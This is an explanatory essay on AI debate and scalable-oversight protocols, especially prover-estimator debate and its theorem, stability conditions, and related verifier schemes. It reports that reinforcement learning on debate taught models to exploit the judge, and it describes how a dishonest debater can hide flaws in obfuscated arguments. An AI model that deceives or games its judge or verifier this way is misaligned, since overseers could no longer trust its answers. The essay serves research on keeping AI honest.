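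The 2023 theorem above assumes that human judges always give the same answer to the same question. Real people disagree, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for that. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the literature. She leaves out one study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

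If nobody objects, the debate still needs a definite answer to continue from. The two debaters generate this answer together by each supplying a random number, so neither can choose it.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. A plan that needs a thousand correct judgements always works if each is certain to be correct, but works only about 37% of the time if each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is $K$-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$. This assumption is related to the later stability condition in the safety case.

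The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$. In the worst case, $K$ is proportional to $T$, and the protocol saves nothing over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get savings only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

Even a "constant" number of judgements can be large. With $K=1$, the published protocol has the verifier collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. Constants like this often come from keeping a proof simple, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce them a great deal, but the protocol is not yet practical to run as an experiment.

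Two further conditions seem harder to relax. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some set of questions.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

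*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument a person can judge may be far longer than one another AI could judge. If the AI version takes 1,000 steps and the human version grows as the cube of that, the human version takes a billion. The natural solution is to expand only the disputed parts, but that reintroduces recursion, and with it obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, is meant to keep recursion while preventing a dishonest debater from winning with such arguments.

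### One prover instead of two

Debate needs two capable players with opposed interests. In a prover-verifier game, a weak verifier may face only one powerful prover, and researchers have tried both training the verifier and keeping it fixed.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. A larger model earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions as a "helpful" prover or its wrong solutions as a "sneaky" prover. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

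Kirchner and colleagues found a tension between how often the model was right and how easy its solutions were to check. They also needed correct answers to train the verifier, and nobody has these for the questions that scalable oversight is about. They hoped that later versions would need few or no labelled answers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a general theory of such games, with any number of provers and verifiers and explicit rules for who messages whom. Debate is the case where two provers compete. The aim is to design the rules so that every equilibrium is a valid proof system, meaning the verifier accepts true claims and rejects false ones. Here too, the guarantee holds only at equilibrium.

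A fixed verifier can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can also output a proof that 53 divides both numbers and that no larger number does, since any number that divides both must also divide their difference, $212-159=53$. A simple program can check this proof, and no model, however it was trained, can make the program accept a wrong answer.

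Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) train "self-proving" models that prove to a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the guarantee against false proofs is the standard one, but the guarantee that the model can prove its correct answers holds only on average over the inputs. The method also works only for computations that already have an interactive proof, which excludes most questions that depend on human judgement.

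UK AISI asks which problems prover-verifier games can give guarantees for, and whether there are useful problems where they provably cannot. Chen and colleagues cite a partial answer by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that a single prover cannot efficiently convince a verifier about every computation that consults an oracle. If the computation's output depends on thousands of unpredictable oracle answers all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

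Chen and colleagues then consider computations that tolerate some wrong answers. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A dishonest prover has to falsify more than 10,000 judgements to change the result, and 500 random checks would catch at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

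In the actual protocols, the verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions, because an early answer can determine which questions come later. If the prover has only polynomial time, the number of human judgements is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however long the computation is. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. That could suit a database, which programmers can encode in this form, but probably not a person's judgement.

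Chen and colleagues argue that a computation based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

This seems right for a review of many studies, but not for their own example, a legal contract. One bad clause in a thousand ruins a contract, so the prover only has to lie about one clause. Asking five people about every clause barely helps, since the prover then has to falsify three answers out of 5,000. In a debate, Bob would name the bad clause. A second debater is therefore most useful when a single error matters, provided the debater can find it.

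### Debates between models

None of these theorems shows that trained models will debate well, and the experimental evidence is still limited. In July 2026, the post *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* reported that reinforcement learning on debate made models' proposed answers more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge.

Irving described a similar effect in Go in his 2026 interview. If developers train a model only to beat an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. A debate judge that does not improve with the debaters may cause the same problem.

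In the same interview, Irving said, without giving figures, that models could not yet sustain an adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns without losing accuracy. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.

If Irving is right, experiments with those models provide little evidence for or against recursive debate. A debate that ends after two turns is too shallow to show whether recursion helps the judge, and it leaves a liar little room to build an obfuscated argument. He expects much stronger models to overcome the loss of accuracy, and thinks theorists can already study on paper what happens then.

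## Prover-estimator debate and its theorem

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument when the rules require him to name the false step, because he cannot find it. Prover-estimator debate removes that requirement. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then bets that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it either, she does not know which way to bet.

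Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025, with a theorem that Alice earns the most by answering correctly if Bob plays well. They corrected an error in the theorem in a July 2026 revision, which keeps the idea of the protocol but changes the condition an argument has to meet. The Alignment Project's agenda refers to the first version, so readers need to know both versions to understand the agenda's questions.

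### A round of the debate

Suppose Alice says that a drug lowers blood pressure because most of the 99 studies of it found that it does. Each subclaim is that one study is sound and found the effect. The players and the judge have agreed in advance that the main claim counts as true if at least 50 of the 99 subclaims are true.

Alice first says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. Each round then has five steps:

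1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He might say, for instance, that two studies from the same laboratory are either both sound or both unsound.
4. A source of random numbers that neither player controls draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule turns these simulated answers into a verdict on the current claim.
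5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After $d$ rounds, the claim is small enough for the judge to evaluate directly. If the claim concerns a part of the argument that Alice has not written out yet, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies that part, as in cross-examination.

The rounds are numbered from $d$ down to 1, and the judge answers in round 0. In round $k$, let $p_k$ be Bob's probability for the current claim and $v_k$ the verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $a_k$ be Alice's bet, which is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The developer chooses the reward ratio $r$, a number below 1.

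| Stage | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|
| Start | $r^{d+1}$ if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer, otherwise 0 |
| Round $k$, from $d$ down to 1 | $r^k\,a_k\,(v_k-p_k)$ |
| Judge's round | $a_0\,(\text{judge's answer}-p_0)$ |

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gave the current claim 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims produce the verdict "true" only 60% of the time. If Alice said 90% was too high, she gains $0.3\,r^k$ on average, and if she said it was too low, she loses the same amount. So Bob loses by contradicting himself only when Alice has correctly predicted the direction.

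Bob could avoid contradictions by giving equally false probabilities at every level, but the judge's answer would expose him in the last round, where the stakes are highest. With three rounds and $r=1/4$, the starting payoff is at most 1/256. The stakes then rise to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4, and finally 1 when the judge answers.

### One flaw among 100 subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the idea with a simple obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player can do better than guess which one.

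If Bob had to choose a subclaim to dispute, he would pick a true one 99 times out of 100 and lose. As the estimator, he says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% probability of being true. The simulated answers always contain one false subclaim, so the verdict is always "false". This matches Bob's answer on the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from this check.

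She now has to pick a subclaim and bet on it. Suppose the judge can settle it straight away:

| Alice's bet on Bob's 99% | Subclaim is true (99% of cases) | Subclaim is false (1% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | $+0.01$ | $-0.99$ | 0 |
| Too high | $-0.01$ | $+0.99$ | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice can't gain from any bet, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her, even though Bob never found it. She has also lost her starting payoff, because Bob's first probability disagreed with her false answer.

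Adding another layer does not help her. If she splits the chosen subclaim into 100 parts and hides any flaw in the same way, each part is false in only one case in 10,000. Bob gives each part a 99.99% probability of being true, and her bets again average zero.

Alice can profit only if she knows more about the flaw than Bob's probabilities reflect. Suppose she knows that the flaw is among the first ten subclaims. Each of those is true 90% of the time, so if Bob still gives them 99%, she can pick one, claim that its probability is too high, and gain 0.09 on average. To prevent this, Bob has to give the first ten 90% and the rest 100%, but he does not need to know which of the ten is false.

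The general principle is computational indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities are good enough if Alice lacks the computing power to distinguish answers drawn from them from the true answers, on average over many questions. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" does not know whether it will rain today, but nobody can make money betting against the forecast unless they can pick out days when it rains more or less often than that.

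### Honest arguments have to be stable

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Alice is honest. Bob can give the same probabilities as before and deny her true claim, while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. Alice knows that any subclaim she picks is true, so she bets "too low", but she gains only 0.01 when the judge agrees.

The drug argument is harder to deny in this way. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies are sound and found the effect. To bring the total below 50, Bob has to reject at least 17 of the 66 in every set of simulated answers. However he spreads these rejections, his probability for some study is off by at least 17/66, or about 26%. Alice picks that study and collects much more.

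These two arguments differ in stability. In the revised version, a decomposition is $\rho$-stable if an error of at most $\delta$ in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\delta$. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. When two thirds of the studies support the conclusion and a majority is enough, $\rho$ is about 4, so errors of 10 percentage points can change the conclusion's probability by about 40 points. When all 100 subclaims must be true, $\rho$ is 100, and errors of one point are enough to overturn the conclusion completely.

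The June 2025 version defines $(\epsilon,\rho)$-stability, where $\rho$ is below 1, using the probability Bob gives each subclaim conditional on the simulated answers to the earlier ones. If each of these probabilities changes by less than $\epsilon$, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than $\rho\epsilon$. The theorem uses $\rho=1/2$, so errors of up to 10 percentage points in the subclaims may change the conclusion's probability by at most 5.

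This caused the error. Suppose a claim is true only if two subclaims are both true, but exactly one of them is false and nobody can tell which. If the random draw labels the first subclaim true, Bob has to give the second a probability of 0, or the verdict may contradict his denial of the main claim. But the draw only simulated an answer, so the second subclaim is still true half the time. Alice picks it, bets that Bob's probability is too low, and gains 1/2 on average while defending a false claim. If the protocol instead uses Bob's overall probability for the second subclaim, which is 1/2, she gains nothing. The revision defines stability with these overall probabilities.

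### Where stable arguments might come from

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proposed a way to make an argument stable. It requires a condition called $s$-supportedness. For every question in the argument that a person is asked, there must be $s$ other questions that bear on the same fact. Each of these must be answered correctly with probability at least $1-\epsilon/4n$, whatever the answers to the others are, where $n$ is the length of the original question.

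Alice can then replace each judgement with a majority vote among $s$ judgements, and repeat the voting at every level of the argument. John von Neumann used a similar method in the 1950s to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If the full argument takes $n^c$ steps to check, $s$ must be proportional to $c^d$. For $c=3$ and $d=4$, each judgement needs on the order of 81 pieces of evidence.

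The requirement about the other answers is the hardest to meet. If 81 studies all analyse the same faulty dataset, each may look reliable on its own, but they will all be wrong together and the vote will not correct the error. The protocol does not detect this. The recipe also makes safety depend on independence, because a vote among correlated sources may give a different answer from the original argument. The July 2026 revision drops both the condition and the recipe, although the agenda still includes questions about them.

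### Theorem 6.1

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a supporting argument that a person with enough time could check step by step. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of strategies available to Alice, such as all models of a certain design and size. The developer also fixes a distribution of questions and a tolerance $\eta>0$, and in the revised version sets $r=1/\rho$.

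**Completeness.** Suppose that all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions have a $\rho$-stable decomposition. Suppose also that, for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions, a single strategy in $\mathcal A$ can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in its decomposition. Then Alice has a strategy in $\mathcal A$ that, against any strategy of Bob's, however much computing power he has, gives her an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of the questions.

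**Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's in $\mathcal A$, there is a strategy for Bob, of limited size, that holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

The second condition for completeness, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call $\mathcal A$-provability, is that Alice knows the answers to the subclaims in her argument as well as the answer to the main question. Soundness requires neither $\mathcal A$-provability nor stability.

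Alice has a single honest strategy that works against every Bob, but the strategy Bob needs to stop a dishonest Alice depends on how she lies. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as possible.

For example, take $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, so that an honest Alice can count on a payoff of at least 1/256. Let $\eta$ be one hundredth of that. If Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her to 0.81/256. She would do better by switching to the honest strategy, so answering 80% correctly cannot be an equilibrium. Theorem 6.2 uses this reasoning to bound how often Alice is right.

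| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice's payoff is at least | $(1-\epsilon)/n$ | $1/\rho^{d+1}$ |
| Size of the Bob who stops a dishonest Alice | $O(q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ | $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ |
| Share of questions Alice gets right at equilibrium | more than $1-4\epsilon$ | more than $1-5\epsilon$ |

The bounds in the last row also require three quantities to be small compared with the honest payoff: $\eta$, the share of unsuitable questions, and the players' distance from an exact equilibrium.

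### Why honesty pays

The revised completeness proof is short. Let $e_k$ be the distance between Bob's probability for the current claim in round $k$ and the truth. Honest Alice always bets in the direction of the truth, and always continues with the subclaim where Bob is furthest off. Every subclaim is then off by at most $e_{k-1}$, and stability keeps the verdict within $\rho\,e_{k-1}$ of the truth. Her average payoff in the round is therefore at least

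$$\frac{1}{\rho^k}\left(e_k-\rho\,e_{k-1}\right)=\frac{e_k}{\rho^k}-\frac{e_{k-1}}{\rho^{k-1}}.$$

In the sum of these payoffs, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, leaving $e_d/\rho^d-e_0$. The judge's round gives Alice $e_0$, which cancels the $-e_0$. Her starting payoff is $(1-e_d)/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. Since $\rho$ is at least 1, the total is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

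Bob's best attempt to deny a true claim illustrates the proof. Suppose $\rho=4$, $d=2$, and he gives a true claim a probability of 0. He can avoid a penalty in the first round if he is off by 1/4 on the subclaims, and in the second if he is off by 1/16 on their parts. The judge then penalizes him by 1/16. If he had agreed with Alice at the start, his penalty would have been only 1/64.

If the argument were less stable, his errors could shrink faster from level to level. The developer can allow for this by setting a larger $\rho$, but the honest payoff falls quickly as $\rho$ grows. With three rounds, the payoff is 1/256 for $\rho=4$ and 1/100,000,000 for $\rho=100$.

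### Why a good enough Bob exists

Soundness is the harder half to prove, because Bob has to cope with subclaims that he cannot solve. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a proposed code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. The proof has to show that Bob, without being much more powerful than Alice, can assign probabilities in cases like this that she cannot profitably challenge.

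It does so by improving Bob step by step against a fixed Alice:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of true and false answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that can tell answers drawn from Bob's probabilities apart from the true answers, with an average advantage of at least $\delta$. A test is a small circuit that may consult Alice.
3. If there is such a test, move Bob's probabilities a little in the direction that reduces its advantage, and correct them so that they still add up to 1.
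4. Repeat until no such test remains.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a method for improving a series of guesses when each new penalty may depend on the guesses so far. A standard result limits the total penalty. Since every correction here responds to a penalty of at least $\delta$, there can be at most about $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections.

Alice's betting is one of the tests, and she would gain nothing by betting against the true probabilities. So once no test has an advantage of $\delta$, she can gain at most $2\delta$ per round on average. Similarly, her starting payoff is at most the starting stake times the sum of $\delta$ and the share of questions she answers correctly. The proof then sets $\delta$ small enough that these gains total at most $\eta$.

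Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because constructing each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The final Bob does not need those answers. He only applies the corrections, each of which requires a limited number of queries to Alice. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, raised the possibility in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this result is too weak to be relevant in practice.

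The construction also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice uses to make her decisions. If Alice knew where the bugs were and Bob couldn't access that knowledge, she could exploit every wrong probability. Irving wrote in the same comments that any result like this needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He thinks developers could arrange this by using similar models for both players and letting Bob see Alice's context or internal reasoning. A much stronger Alice could still make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

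### What Bob costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure Bob's computing power by how many times he has to consult Alice.

- **Branching.** Bob keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers to the $q$ subclaims, and there are $2^q$ combinations. This makes the bound exponential in $q$.
- **Depth.** Alice has a chance to gain in every round, so Bob has to be more accurate when there are more rounds. This contributes $d^2$.
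- **Error.** Halving $\eta$ quadruples the bound.
- **Stability.** $\rho$ does not appear in the formula, but $\eta$ is only useful if it is much smaller than the honest payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. The factor $1/\eta^2$ therefore grows at least as fast as $\rho^{2(d+1)}$, which also makes depth much more expensive than $d^2$ suggests.

With $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and $\eta$ set to one hundredth of the honest payoff, $1/\eta^2$ is about 655 million. If each claim has ten subclaims and the question is 1,000 bits long, the bound is roughly $6\times10^{22}$ queries, ignoring constant factors. For the drug argument, which has 99 studies, the factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about $10^{89}$.

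These upper limits cover every possible Alice, and particular cases can be much easier. In the example with one flaw among 100, Bob needs no queries because he can give every subclaim 99%. But the figures show that the theorem is far from a practical training method. UK AISI asks theorists whether any of the factors can be removed.

The June 2025 version has a similar problem. Its honest payoff is about $1/n$, so $\eta$ must be smaller than that, and Bob's computation grows at least as fast as $n^3$. Doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out the whole argument, requires about $n^c$ computation. Recursion therefore saves work only if the argument takes more than about $n^3$ steps. For such arguments the theorem gives an improvement, but only for very large $n$. The width it prescribes is proportional to $c\,(8/\epsilon)^c$, which for $c=4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ is about 160 million subclaims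 per claim, and that number appears in the exponent.

The human judge has much less to do, since each debate ends with one question. But an honest Alice's average payoff may be only 1/256 higher than that of an Alice who is always wrong, while the payoff from a single debate can be as large as 1, so a developer would need many debates to detect the difference reliably.

### What follows from the theorem

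For suitable problems, the theorem supports UK AISI's reading that "in equilibrium, most of the time, the prover's claims are correct". This is a substantial result because no earlier recursive protocol offered such a guarantee for debaters with similar computing power.

"Most of the time" refers to an average over the distribution of questions. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, Alice may be wrong about almost 5% of them, and the theorem doesn't limit which ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later presented a different protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. Under this protocol, honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so Bob's strategy no longer has to depend on Alice's.

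The protocol does not guarantee a correct answer to unstable problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety, because Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low. But an honest Alice's payoff may be just as low, in which case she has no incentive to prefer the truth. UK AISI notes that where no perfect answer exists, the debate "could output anything". The protocol is safe in these cases only if the developer notices the low payoffs and ignores the answers. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is playing close to his best, since a weak Bob may let Alice earn a high payoff by lying.

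Nobody has shown how many real questions have stable arguments. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Prover-estimator debate avoids rewarding obfuscated arguments only by giving up on sound arguments that are just as fragile. Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability rules out any argument where errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

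This objection seems right, and the revision only partly addresses it. A larger $\rho$ lets in more fragile arguments, but the drawback grows with every level. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said AISI hoped to support more experiments with human participants. Barnes also thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. If so, the theorem would cover more of the questions that matter.

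The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium it describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob, the estimator, several times for each update to Alice, the prover, so that he stays close to his best response. Guan and Hou tried this in *When Debate Fails* (2026), where two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters debated questions about long reading passages. The estimator was updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The models settled into degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, and did not become reliably truthful.

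Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to training by gradient descent, and that the small size of the models is not the main reason. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. A model this small may be unable to break down a claim properly or give sensible probabilities, whatever the rewards. They also trained the estimator to match correct labels for the subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it for winning the debate. Such labels are available for a reading test but not for the questions the protocol is meant for.

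## Stability, independent evidence and honesty: what the agenda asks about the theorem

Most of UK AISI's questions about prover-estimator debate concern its definitions. The theorem covers only stable arguments, and the 2025 method for making arguments stable relied on independent evidence. The theorem's conclusion is about correct answers, although an honest best guess may sometimes be the most anyone can get. Better definitions could extend the theorem to more questions or make it less demanding to use.

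### A better measure of stability

Suppose someone concludes that it rained overnight from five signs, such as wet pavement and full gutters, and treats any three as enough. If they have a 10% chance of misreading each sign, misreadings can overturn their conclusion at most 17% of the time, even if the misreadings tend to happen together. Now suppose a traveller will reach an island by noon only if five connections all run on time. If there is a 10% chance of being wrong about each connection, the chance of being wrong about the arrival can be as high as 50%. In the revised theorem, $\rho$ is 5/3 for the first argument and 5 for the second.

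The June 2025 definition excluded any argument with even one indispensable step, because an error in that step carries over fully to the conclusion. UK AISI notes that most real arguments have such a step. For example, someone has to decide what a vague question means before gathering evidence, and a wrong reading can invalidate everything that follows. The theorem assumed that everyone, including Bob, already knew the right answers to these steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

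The agenda therefore asks whether there is a better definition of stability. Li and colleagues have largely answered this by showing that the condition amounts to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to look at. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that every set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if false has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

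In the earlier drug example, overturning the conclusion takes at least 17 errors among the 66 supporting studies. Each study gets a weight of 1/17, so the weights add up to about 3.9. An indispensable step gets a weight of 1, so including one in the argument raises the total to about 4.9. A single indispensable step therefore adds little, but a hundred of them would add 100.

Bob can also use the weights as a strategy. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim, repeating until a judge checks the last one. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance in each round of picking a subclaim that is also false.

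With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, a lie loses at least one debate in 64. About 290 debates, each needing one human judgement, would expose it with 99% probability. Checking every final subclaim would take about 970,000 judgements. If Alice had only 50 supporting studies out of 99, $\rho$ would be 50, and exposing a lie with 99% probability would take about 576,000 debates.

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that guarantees could hold only on average over many questions. The new protocol, which Brown-Cohen helped design, shows that this view was too pessimistic for stable arguments.

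Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and the judge would be asked a different question for each final subclaim. Then any checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ judgements for $d$ rounds, or about 63 in the example above. This count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, and the bound holds even if he and the judge can see the whole argument and question Alice freely. A better protocol would have to exploit some structure in how people judge. The proof that IP = PSPACE exploits the structure of ordinary computations, but doing the same here would require something like the source code of a person's judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

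This is a strong result, but it assumes that an honest Alice is never wrong about a subclaim. Suppose she misjudges 3% of the final subclaims that Bob might pick. She then loses about 3% of the debates in which she defends a true claim, while the theorem guarantees only that a liar loses at least 1.6% of debates. The judge therefore can't reject a claim just because Alice lost one debate about it. UK AISI asked for a weaker accuracy requirement in prover-estimator debate, and the new protocol needs one too.

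### What is left of the estimator questions

UK AISI also asks whether theorists can remove any of the factors in the bound on Bob's computing power, or show that the bound is tight. It attributes the worst factor, which is exponential in the number of subclaims $q$, to the conditional probabilities in the 2025 definition of stability. But the July 2026 revision removes those probabilities from the definition, and the factor still grows from $2^{2q}$ to $2^{3q}$.

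Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a partial improvement that was already available, an algorithm by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that would replace the 2025 version's $2^{2q}$ with $2^q$ multiplied by a factor about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks. For a model with a trillion weights, the new bound is smaller only when a claim has about 40 subclaims or more, and at that size both bounds are far too large to be useful.

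The agenda's other question about Bob is whether constructing him requires exponential time. A proof that it does might show that a fast way to find Bob's probabilities would also solve some problem that theorists believe is hard. A more useful answer would be a natural assumption under which a fast procedure works. For instance, the existing procedure uses the true answers only to measure how well each test separates them from Bob's, so a supply of questions with known answers might make part of it practical. But developers have few such questions in the cases where they need debate most.

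The protocol by Li and colleagues makes both questions less urgent, because Bob no longer has to estimate anything and only has to calculate the weights. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, but a complicated rule can have nearly $2^q$ sets of subclaims that overturn the conclusion, so Bob's work may still be exponential in $q$.

### Can redundancy make a fragile argument stable?

Engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts if each part fails less often than a fixed threshold. For example, if three parts each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. With nine parts in three such groups, a majority vote among the groups fails about three times in ten million. Results of this kind are called threshold theorems, and UK AISI asks for similar ones about arguments in natural language.

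Voting alone can't provide them. Li and colleagues show in their lower bound that sensitivities multiply when one argument supports the steps of another. An argument that needs 100 true subclaims has a sensitivity of 100. If Alice supports each subclaim with a majority vote among five pieces of evidence, the sensitivity rises to about 167. A liar can pick one subclaim at random and falsify three of its five pieces of evidence. Any particular piece is then false only 0.6% of the time, compared with 1% for each subclaim before, so the lie is harder to find.

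The engineers' method works because the parts fail independently, while a dishonest debater can choose errors that occur together. A threshold theorem for debate therefore needs some assumption that limits coordinated errors. The 2025 recipe used $s$-supportedness for this, but the revised paper has no replacement for it.

UK AISI suggests distinguishing accidental mistakes from intentional ones. Suppose a research plan has 1,000 steps, only one of which is critical, and Alice gets one step wrong. A random mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the plan, but if she chooses which step to get wrong, she can ruin it every time. UK AISI asks theorists to formalise the idea that a protocol might need less stability if it only has to prevent intentional mistakes. This would be valuable because many arguments hold up against accidental mistakes even though a saboteur could easily overturn them.

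### Bringing back counterarguments

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can only give probabilities. Suppose he knows that most of the blood-pressure studies used a monitor that the manufacturer later recalled. He can lower his probabilities for those studies, but he can't tell the judge why. Alice then picks one study, and the judge has to evaluate it without knowing about the recall.

UK AISI asks for a protocol that restores counterarguments and cross-examination without also restoring obfuscated arguments. But if Bob can make claims of his own, he can obfuscate too. A natural approach would be to swap the roles whenever Bob objects, so that Alice estimates the probabilities of his subclaims, but this would require a proof that the protocol still rewards honesty after several swaps.

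The protocol by Li and colleagues restores one objection, that an argument is too sensitive. Apart from that, Bob's strategy uses only the structure of Alice's argument, not what he knows about drugs or monitors. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using that knowledge.

The agenda also suggests borrowing from multi-prover interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate, like a detective interviewing suspects in separate rooms. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect from a single model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking another, so no answer can depend on the other questions.

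The model works through the whole computation, including every human judgement in it, and encodes the record so that the verifier can check it by reading only a few entries. The verifier then compares a random sample of the claimed judgements with real human ones. This works if the computation is robust to a small fraction of wrong judgements, as with the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues. Unlike debate, it doesn't require assuming that one of the models is truthful.

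In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human judge, Guan and colleagues checked computations of up to 67 million judgements. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. After a one-time setup, it checked the largest computation in an eighth of the time needed to run it directly. But a sample this small gives that much assurance only if the result would still hold with roughly 30% of the judgements wrong, and most arguments could not tolerate that many errors. The model also has to carry out the full computation, so the method lacks the main advantage of recursive debate. The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not rewind.

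### Five reports from one source

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory has closed, then sees five news reports saying it has. Each report is right 80% of the time, so a single report makes the odds 4 to 1. If the five reports are independent, the odds are $4^5$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the reader should be 99.9% confident. If all five copied the same press agency, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the reader should be 80% confident. A reader who treated the copied reports as independent would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about 200.

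Even a small chance of copying makes a large difference. The table shows how confident the reader should be when all the reports agree.

| Number of reports | All independent | All from one source | 10% chance that all come from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | More than 99.99% | 80% | 82% |

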